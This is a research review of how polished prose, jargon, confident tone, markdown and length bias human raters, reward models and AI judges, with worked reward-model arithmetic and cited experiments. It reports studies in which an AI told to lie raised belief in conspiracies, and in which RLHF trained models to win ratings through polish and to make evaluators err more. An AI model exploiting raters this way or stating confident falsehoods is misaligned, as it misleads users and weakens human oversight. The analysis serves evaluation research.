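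Every added claim changes the content, so this is not strictly an effect of style. Ten apparent facts in favor of a policy should normally impress a reader more than two. But nobody can check ten facts in the middle of a conversation, so readers have to go by how well informed the model seems. A model can seem well informed with false claims as easily as with true ones. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study may have raised confidence in a similar way.

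The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. A model under pressure to supply more facts may persuade people with true ones, but also run out of them and start stating false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they accepted true claims and rejected false ones, so their result isn't evidence of either a lower threshold for accepting claims or a poorer ability to tell true claims from false ones. It does suggest that readers weren't rewarding accuracy.

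*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people can tell truth from falsehood. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory, and came away with more trust in AI.

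Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of the supporting arguments. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies. The model was presumably just as articulate under that instruction, so its persuasiveness depended heavily on the content of its arguments and not on eloquence alone.

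Style and substance are also hard to separate in ordinary conversations. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, then analyzed the language of its answers. Differences between people mattered most to how credible they found the material. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. After accounting for these differences, answers with richer meaning and a more positive tone were still associated with higher credibility ratings. This is consistent with an effect of style but doesn't establish one, because each person had a different conversation and answers with richer meaning may simply have been better.

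### How much confidence comes from having any AI answer

An experiment that compares polished with plain AI answers leaves out the case where the person gets no AI answer. In experiments with 3,132 participants in 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found that wrong advice from an AI made people more confident. They didn't vary the style of the advice, so some false confidence comes from simply being given an answer.

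To separate the effect of polished prose from the effect of seeing any answer, an experiment needs a group that sees no chatbot answer, a group that sees a curt one, and a group that sees a polished one. Suppose that people facing a hard question are 40% confident in their own answer, 60% confident after a curt wrong answer from a chatbot, and 65% confident after a polished wrong answer. A researcher who compares only the polished answer with no answer will find a rise of 25 points and may attribute all of it to the prose, which added only 5. Comparing only the two chatbot answers gives the correct effect of style but misses the 20-point rise that even a curt wrong answer produces.

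Yazan and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, so their experiment can show what warmth adds but not how often people would have made the same mistakes without a chatbot. Other studies they review compare chatbots with no chatbot or with a search engine. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, people with access to an AI did worse than people without it, even when they could also search the web. Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of these participants considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". These comments may reflect trust in style, but they are only people's own accounts of their reasons, and a wrong answer may also sound reasonable because its argument is plausible.

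Having an AI answer at hand may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm*, an opinion piece about research from Milano-Bicocca, the École Normale Supérieure and Sapienza University, argues that chatbots no longer let us say "I don't know". Experiments can't detect this change if they force participants to pick an answer or evaluators to call an answer right or wrong. An evaluator who would abstain on a curt answer might approve a polished one, which would mean a lower threshold for approval, but researchers could see this only if evaluators were allowed to abstain.

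### Evaluators' habits over a long session

Most of these experiments are short. Yazan and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes on the task, and Liao and Sundar's participants read one answer. People who rate AI answers for a living do it for hours, and their habits could change over that time.

Researchers who followed evaluators through several rounds of judging AI answers reported that, as the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as form and fluency and increasingly accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. The researchers attributed this to the effort of verification. When checking an answer takes more effort than evaluators can spare, they can only judge it by how it looks.

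Their observations fit both kinds of failure. An evaluator who stops checking and approves whatever reads well will accept more wrong answers and probably more right ones, which looks like leniency. The evaluator should also get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since checking was the main way to do so. Varying the density of the tasks separately from their order would help, because a tired evaluator and one with a harder task may behave similarly but need different remedies.

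## Human preference ratings and the models trained on them

Developers train chatbots on raters' choices, so a taste for polished prose among raters can change how chatbots write.

### How a rating becomes a training target

Training on human preferences usually takes three steps:

1. Raters choose between pairs of answers, which gives the developer preference data.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. This means adjusting it to make the choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, by minimizing the sum of −ln P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the sum, and a pair in which the chosen answer scores two points higher adds only 0.13.
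3. The developer uses the scores to change what users get. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot itself stays the same but writes N answers to each request, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

Some developers leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, making the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. With either method, the chatbot learns to produce whatever features raters tend to choose, including ones they never meant to reward.

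In a hypothetical study, raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one. They pick the right answer 85% of the time in the half of the pairs where it is more polished, but only 55% of the time in the half where the wrong answer is more polished.

| | Pairs | Right answer wins | Polished answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer more polished | 500 | 425 | 425 |
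| Wrong answer more polished | 500 | 275 | 225 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 700 | 650 |

The right answer wins 70% of the time and the polished one 65%, so training rewards polish almost as much as correctness.

The reward model's scores show by how much. Say that being right adds a points to an answer's score and being polished adds p points. To match the raters' choices, the scores must satisfy

a + p = ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

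a − p = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

so a is about 0.97 and p is about 0.77. A chatbot that raises its accuracy from 70% to 80% gains about 0.10 points per answer on average. One that starts polishing all its answers gains 0.77, probably with much less trouble. Polishing would even pay if it made the chatbot less accurate, as long as accuracy fell by less than 79 percentage points.

Training on these scores wouldn't necessarily make the chatbot less accurate, because answers that are both correct and polished score highest. The danger is greatest on questions the chatbot can't answer correctly, because polish is then the only way to raise its score.

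The calculation also assumes that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can detect only polish, the best fit gives answers an extra 0.62 points, or ln(0.65 / 0.35), for being polished and none for being right. The reward model would then score the polished answer higher in all 1,000 pairs, although the raters chose it in only 650.

### Assertive answers and complex answers

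*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what raters' overall scores reflect. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

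The crowdworkers also had trouble judging factual errors separately from everything else. Some of the texts, included as an attention check, answered a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no less factual, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it influence their judgment of each type of error.

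In the main experiment, the three researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write more or less assertively, or in more or less complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
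|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Use short words and simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Use long words and technical terms | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The researchers found that the authoritative texts were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain factual errors. The crowdworkers marked errors in the authoritative texts only a third as often as in the cautious ones, although their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Even if every text they marked did contain an error, they caught only about 9% of the authoritative texts with errors, compared with 57% of the cautious ones.

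Complexity had little effect on perceived factual errors. Crowdworkers found them in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts, so the crowdworkers' count was slightly closer to theirs for those texts. Complex language may have made repetition harder to notice, though. The researchers found it in 15.2% of the complex texts, and the crowdworkers in only 3.2%.

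The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with factual errors in 6 of 48 cautious texts and 14 of 57 authoritative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also knew their own hypothesis. Part of the large gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers may come from combining several crowdworkers' marks by majority, which discards an error that only one of them noticed. That wouldn't explain why the gap was so much wider for authoritative texts.

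The models wrote each version from scratch, so the versions differed in content as well as tone. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment is still good evidence that raters miss more errors in assertive answers, but it can't show how many they would miss if only the tone changed.

Overall quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). But good answers may simply sound more assertive, and Chevi and colleagues found no advantage for an authoritative tone in the preference data they analyzed.

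*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of jargon more carefully than earlier work. The study had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add jargon, then rewrite them again to remove it. Because both versions were rewritten, the comparison was less likely to pick up side effects of rewriting itself. In one example, a plain sentence about blood pressure and weight became a claim that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis." People favored jargon less in these controlled pairs than in existing preference data. This fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon makes an explanation less satisfying when it replaces plain wording that already explained something.

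Raters seem to like polished prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters compared scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. They tended to prefer the paraphrases, mostly for clarity and excitement, although there was no clear preference for many texts and individual raters differed a lot. The raters said they found everything except clarity hard to judge. These ratings don't show whether the raters also believed the clearer text more.

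### Factual errors against short or clumsy answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were wrong. They used GPT-4 to write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand where necessary. Some answers had minor factual errors, such as invented names. Others had major ones, such as a recommendation to cope with stress through ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Other answers were factually correct but contained spelling or grammar mistakes like those of someone learning English.

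The raters compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two answers have ratings R(A) and R(B), then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward.

| Kind of answer | Rating from crowdworkers | Rating from experts |
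|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |

(All but the second row are for answers of about 100 words.)

Among crowdworkers, several major factual errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, grammar mistakes by 76, and being half as long by 121. A long answer with major errors would therefore be expected to score 58% against a short correct one. Among experts, major errors lowered the rating by 270 points, twice as much as being short and five times as much as grammar mistakes. The long answer with major errors would then be expected to score only 31% against the short correct one.

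Wu and Aji conclude that raters favor factually wrong answers over short or ungrammatical ones. The crowdworkers did, at least when the alternative was a short answer. But the experts rated clumsy but correct answers well above answers with major errors, and were lenient only towards a single minor error.

When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to compare answers on accuracy alone, short answers with major errors got nearly the same rating as short correct ones (955 and 963). The crowdworkers apparently either didn't notice the errors or didn't care enough to mark them down. A preference for long answers would not show this by itself, because crowdworkers could like a long answer and still be aware of its errors.

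Inattention could explain much of this, perhaps more than persuasive prose does. The crowdworkers' choices agreed with the experts' hardly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People who choose almost at random give everything a rating near 1000. The crowdworkers' choices weren't entirely random, since they clearly favored longer answers, but they could see length without reading.

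The experts' ratings are also uncertain because they come from 200 comparisons, with as few as 28 for some kinds of answer. Gaps of a few dozen points therefore mean little. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the topics of the questions, which didn't require specialist knowledge. Wu and Aji also ran the comparisons with AI judges, which had biases of their own.

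Later studies differ on how much people care about layout. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, an answer with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the version with headings, bullets and bold type in 57% of 60 verdicts, which doesn't rule out that they had no preference.

### Programmers who could run the code

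Programming answers are easier to check than most, because the reader can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than necessary.

Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with ones written by people. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time. All 12 copied code into their own programming tools to test at least part of an answer.

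When asked why they had missed errors, seven of the programmers mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. But Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between expertise in a topic and missing errors, which isn't surprising with so few participants. They also observed that programmers had the most trouble when an answer was hard to verify, for instance because checking it required reading long documentation.

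These results are easy to overstate. The programmers preferred the human answer about two-thirds of the time and rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.4 against 3.2). The 77% figure is evidence that they were drawn to wrong answers only if it is higher than the share of wrong answers among all the ChatGPT answers they saw. There is also no figure for how often they wrongly rejected a correct answer, so we can't tell how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

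The comparison also didn't isolate style, because ChatGPT's answers and the human ones differed in content, length and tone. In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers used more formal, analytical and confident language than the human ones. The programmers' explanations suggest that this style helped ChatGPT's answers, but people often don't know what influenced them.

The study tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the 52% figure is out of date.

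### Knowingly choosing a falsehood

Raters may choose an answer even when they know it is wrong. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 online workers made five choices each. In each choice, they compared two ChatGPT answers to a question about an event too recent for the model to know about. One answer included a warning that the model might not know, and the other was confident and false. Although the instructions explained this, participants chose the false answer 69.6% of the time.

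In a second version, participants had to say afterwards whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. The 80 participants in this version picked the falsehood 68% of the time.

Participants knew which answer was false, so their choices aren't evidence of inflated trust. Those choices would still be a problem for training, because choosing a confident falsehood affects a reward model the same way whether the rater believes it or only enjoys it.

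However, the figures may not be typical of raters. In the second version, people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree made nearly all of the choices of a falsehood. They picked the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with 16% for people with graduate degrees and 10% for people who had finished only high school. There is no obvious reason for people with a bachelor's degree to differ so sharply from both other groups, so some of them may have misunderstood the task or rushed. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat each person's five choices as independent. In their feedback, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence.

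Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also offered people a version of ChatGPT's answers with true statements bolded and underlined and false ones crossed out in gray. People preferred the unmarked version 60% of the time, but the preference disappeared (51%) when they knew they would have to judge a sentence from the answer. Participants said the markings helped with checking facts but the unmarked version looked neater. At least some of the preference for neat text seems to depend on having nothing at stake.

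### The preference for less humanlike text

Several experiments with chatbot users tested a warm or chatty manner. If people liked such a manner, training on their preferences should make chatbots chattier, but the preference data suggest otherwise. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how humanlike a text sounds by using an older language model, GPT-2, to compare two probabilities:

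humanlike tone = ln [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

In five collections of preference data, the answers people chose were slightly less humanlike than the ones they rejected, by 1% to 4%. On the scale used to measure humanlikeness, a friendly greeting scores above zero and computer code scores below it. One collection had enough detail to compare topics, and the pattern held there for religion, relationships, elections and others, but there was no significant difference for greetings.

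The differences are small, and the chosen answers may have been better in other ways. But they count against the idea that raters prefer any answer that sounds friendly. Some participants in a follow-up study disliked chatbots that pretended to have feelings, or found the less humanlike answers "less wordy" and more to the point.

People who prefer less humanlike text may do so because they like sophisticated prose. Cheng and colleagues found that the least humanlike texts tended to have longer words, longer sentences and more analytical language, all of which make writing seem learned. Because the study measured tone as a whole, it can't separate a dislike of chatter from a liking for formal writing.

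### Style in reward models

Reward models' preferences can differ from those of human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same large preference dataset. They used the controlled pairs described above to test jargon, and similar pairs to test length, lists, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the models' choices with the majority's.

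When responses differed in jargon or vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Their preference for lists was close to people's. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36).

The training data showed only a slight preference for jargon. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The invented example suggests how this slight preference could grow. A reward model that can't detect whether an answer is correct will rely on features it can detect, and it will apply them to every pair. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with other qualities, such as detail and expertise, that raters may have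 been rewarding.

Other researchers have found that trivial features have similar effects. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can influence scores. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward scores also vary with how closely an answer matches the style of particular language models. This accounts for about 1% of the variation in how answers rank on average, but 4% to 16% for individual models.

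In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a "style-conflict" test set from human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Five reward models agreed with the human choice 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance, and individual models ranged from 20% to 51%. These pairs are presumably harder than usual, so the reward models may do much better on ordinary ones.

Researchers have tried to remove these biases in two ways. In one, Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained the reward models on pairs of answers in which the one with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but only 3 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, which the models hadn't originally favored more than people did. This training teaches a reward model that a feature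 is bad, when ideally it would learn that the feature is irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues edited the reward models without retraining them. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculates the score as a weighted sum, w · h, plus a constant. The researchers looked for a direction, C, in which these numbers shift as answers get longer (or more confident, or more flattering). They then reduced the part of the weights that points in that direction:

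new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

With λ at 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. Smaller values remove only part of the effect, which may be wise because a direction that tracks length probably also tracks useful detail. Liu and colleagues chose each λ so that the reward model would lose little accuracy on ordinary pairs. Combining several such edits raised the reward models' average agreement with people on the style-conflict pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large improvement but still about the level of chance.

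(Public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by the same kind of pairwise votes, have a related problem and try to correct for it statistically.)

### Style in the trained chatbots

Hosking and colleagues found evidence, which they call preliminary, that chatbots pick up these preferences in training. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, with models that had not been trained this way. At the same quality rating, Llama 2's answers were more assertive, but the models also differed in many other ways.

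In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots by reinforcement learning, once with an ordinary reward model and once with its edited version. The unedited model had done worst on the style-conflict pairs, agreeing with people on only 20% of them. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10 and scored them for unnecessary verbosity.

| Chatbot | Training | Average words | Verbosity | Quality |
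|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 0.53 | 4.24 |
| | Ordinary reward model | 331 | 0.74 | 4.29 |
| | Edited reward model | 285 | 0.58 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 0.66 | 3.85 |
| | Ordinary reward model | 318 | 0.70 | 4.02 |
| | Edited reward model | 291 | 0.55 | 4.01 |

With the ordinary reward model, Qwen's answers became 21% longer and hardly any better. The edited reward model avoided most of the extra length and improved quality more. Llama's answers lengthened less, by about 6%, and the edit made no difference to their quality. Only the reward model changed, so this is good evidence that a bias in its scores carries over into the chatbot's writing. The evidence about quality is weaker, because an AI judge may have its own stylistic preferences and the table doesn't include a separate measure of accuracy.

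Even a small amount of preference data can shift a chatbot's style. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 model on 500 pairs drawn at random from preference data. Its answers became less humanlike, in line with the slight preference for such answers in the data.

A change in style would be fairly harmless if evaluators could still recognize mistakes, but Wen and colleagues (2024) found that people made more errors judging a language model's answers after the model was trained on human feedback.

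## Controlled tests of AI judges

Researchers can cheaply show an AI judge thousands of pairs of answers, and earlier pairs don't affect its later judgments. This lets them test AI judges for style bias under tighter controls than most studies of human raters use.

### The paired test and the bias score

The basic test shows the judge an answer and a restyled version of it, for example with headings and bullet points instead of plain paragraphs, and asks which is better. The judge can also call a tie, which is the correct verdict if all that matters is what the answers claim. The result is a bias score:

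b = P(altered version preferred) − P(original preferred)

Suppose a judge compares 50 pairs. It prefers the version with headings and bullets 40 times, prefers the plain original twice, and calls 8 ties. Then b is 0.80 − 0.04, or 0.76. A judge that always prefers the altered version scores 1, and one that always prefers the original scores −1. A judge that calls every pair a tie scores 0, but so does one that picks each version half the time. Some judges also favor whichever answer comes first, so the researcher should show every pair in both orders and average the results.

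A judge can get a high score even if it gives style little weight, because when two answers make the same claims, a faint preference can settle every comparison. A judge with a score of 1 might still reject a well-formatted answer that contains a mistake. To find out whether style can make a judge prefer a wrong answer, researchers have to restyle the worse of two answers.

### Headings and bullet points

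In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik ran the paired test on five AI judges. The test used 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, following instructions and creative writing. Each question had two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, bullets and bold type. Two people also compared 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use.

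| | Bias score, all 50 pairs in both orders | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose plain prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | | 57% | 43% |

Four of the judges clearly favored markdown, while GPT-4o's score was small enough to be due to chance. Three of the judges never called a tie on the 30 pairs, although the two versions in each pair had the same content. Judges that rarely call ties will get high scores even if their preference is slight.

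The human results come from just two people, Soumik and a volunteer, who agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik excluded the answers of a third person, who picked the first response in all 30 pairs. The 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but even the top of that range, 70%, is below the rate of four of the five AI judges.

The preference also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had preference scores of 1.00 on mathematics questions, but only 0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real advantage, since headings and lists can make technical material easier to follow. That would make part of the preference reasonable, though the two people didn't clearly share the preference.

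"Style" in this test means only markdown. A judge that favors bullet points doesn't necessarily favor long words or a confident tone, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of sophisticated prose.

### Two very different measurements of verbosity bias

Soumik also had a model expand short answers without adding new facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer came out shorter than the original. The first analysis overlooked this and treated the first answer in each pair as the longer one. The revised version, from April 2026, counts words instead, and its scores differ substantially. (One passage in it still describes all five judges as preferring shorter answers, which the new scores contradict.)

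Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no verbosity bias. They used MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. The largest of the 21 correlations was 0.0103, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

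| | Soumik: bias score for longer answers | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The difference in scales is too small to explain the gap. If every pair differed by the same number of words and there were no ties, the correlation would roughly equal the bias score. Chance explains some of the gap. With only 50 pairs and few ties, a judge with no preference could get a bias score anywhere between about −0.27 and 0.27. Only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly outside that range.

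A bigger difference is that Soumik's pairs differ mainly in padding, whereas MT-Bench answers come from different models and differ in many ways, including quality. A longer MT-Bench answer might be more thorough, or it might ramble. The correlation therefore combines the effect of length on a judge's verdicts with the effect of whatever comes with length. These effects can cancel out, so a judge that favors padding can have a correlation near zero if the longer answers also tend to be a little worse.

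The judge also has more information for choosing between the answers in a natural pair. If one answer is plainly better, a slight bias toward length won't change the verdict. Verbosity bias may therefore be strong when the answers are otherwise about equal and weak when they aren't, which would fit both sets of results.

The correlations are also oddly small. With the 2,391 pairs in MT-Bench, a correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 through chance alone, yet all 21 are within about 0.01 of zero. The results aren't independent, since the judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, but an error in matching lengths to answers after swapping their order could also produce correlations this close to zero. Norman and colleagues caution against concluding that verbosity bias is gone. They used one prompt, and they switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally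 reason before answering.

The two studies also disagree about position bias, and this time the constructed pairs gave the smaller figures. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and found a position bias of at most 0.04. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first answer about 62.5% of the time, equivalent to a bias score of 0.25 if it called no ties. Identical answers are easy to recognize as a tie, so that test may miss a bias that appears when the answers differ and the choice is hard.

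The newest judges that Norman and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February and March 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. Soumik ran his tests between April and June 2025. Neither set of figures necessarily describes current judges.

### Padding that adds claims

Tests of verbosity bias assume that a writer can lengthen an answer without changing what it claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* and found reason to doubt it. They had a language model edit single scientific claims, then asked three people whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original evidence supported.

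At first, the model padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". Each phrase adds a claim. For example, "as is well known" means that the finding is widely accepted. Most annotators thought the claim had changed in about two-thirds of the first batch of 46 padded sentences. A program that rejected such phrases reduced this to about one in nine.

One of the three annotators still thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Agreement on the length edits was so low that the researchers dropped them from the main experiment. All three annotators nearly always agreed that changes of format, word order or register (how formal the wording is) left a claim intact.

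Verbosity tests are weaker evidence of length bias when a model adds the padding and nobody checks it, because a judge that prefers the longer version may be responding to a new claim in the padding. That preference could still be a mistake, since an added claim doesn't make an answer more accurate, but it would be a different mistake from preferring length.

### Emotional wording and invented citations

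*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, an automated set of tests for twelve biases in AI judges. Some of the biases concern how an answer reads, including its length, emotional tone and citations. Others concern the answer's position, the name of the model that wrote it, or a statement that 90% of people preferred it. CALM also tests whether judges favor their own answers and overlook faulty reasoning.

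For most of the biases, CALM gives the judge a pair of answers, alters something, and measures how often the verdict stays the same:

robustness rate = pairs with the same verdict before and after / all pairs

This needs a baseline, because a judge may change its verdict when it sees the same material a second time. The table shows the rates for three of the tests, converted to the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first three columns of figures come from questions about facts, mathematics and science, and the last two come from preference datasets.

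| | Nothing altered | Longer | Emotional tone | Nothing altered | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 9.4 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.0 | 8.5 | 34.7 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 2.3 | 30.1 | 7.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 34.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.6 | 11.6 | 34.9 | 9.6 | 22.1 |

Extra length changed between 2% and 12% of verdicts, and emotional wording changed far more. An invented citation swayed some judges a lot but GPT-4-Turbo hardly at all. A made-up book reference swayed judges more than a made-up web address.

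The robustness rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. A judge that switches towards the longer answer in 10% of pairs and away from it in another 10% has a robustness rate of 80% but no overall shift towards longer answers. Jiayi Ye and colleagues found that some judges favored longer answers and others shorter ones. The emotion test moved verdicts most, and its direction was clearer, because judges tended to mark emotional answers down.

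The judges may have had good reason. CALM's example of a frustrated tone includes the claim that a comparison of two decimals "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". The length test has a similar problem, because its example of a lengthened answer is chattier as well as longer. A short piece of arithmetic becomes "First, let's look at the top numbers, ya know?", and some judges may have disliked the chattiness.

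The six judges date from 2024 or earlier, so CALM is now useful mainly as a method that other researchers can apply to newer judges without human raters.

### Judges that reason before answering

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which should make them rely less on how an answer looks. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this with three small Qwen 3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning step. To measure verbosity bias, they took pairs of answers in which one was verifiably right and had another model lengthen the wrong one, which can show whether extra words lead a judge to prefer it.

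The largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, scored 74% on these pairs without reasoning and 83% with it. Length also produced this model's lowest score among the six biases in both modes. On the other five, which included position, majority opinion and irrelevant details, it scored 83% to 91% without reasoning and 91% to 94% with it.

The paper describes these scores as consistency in some places and accuracy in others, which makes it hard to tell how many errors the padding caused. On difficult chat questions, for example, reasoning raised the score on padded pairs from 59% to 72%, but it also raised accuracy on the ordinary version of those questions from 60% to 79%. Reasoning may make the judge less dependent on length by making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That would be better than training the judge to penalize length, which would make it reject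 good long answers too.

These models are much smaller than the ones companies use as judges, and a large model without reasoning might do as well as a small model with reasoning.

### Register, jargon and certainty

None of these tests set out to make an answer's vocabulary more complex or technical. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for reward models, using controlled pairs that varied jargon, and the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. For prompted judges, Jianlin Chen and colleagues came closer by editing register. They had seven judges grade how well each scientific claim matched its evidence and counted how often an edit changed the verdict.

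| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different format | No | 2.9% |
| Different register | No | 5.3% |
| Clauses in a different order | No | 8.4% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Stated conditions removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Claim extended to a new domain | Yes | 44.5% |

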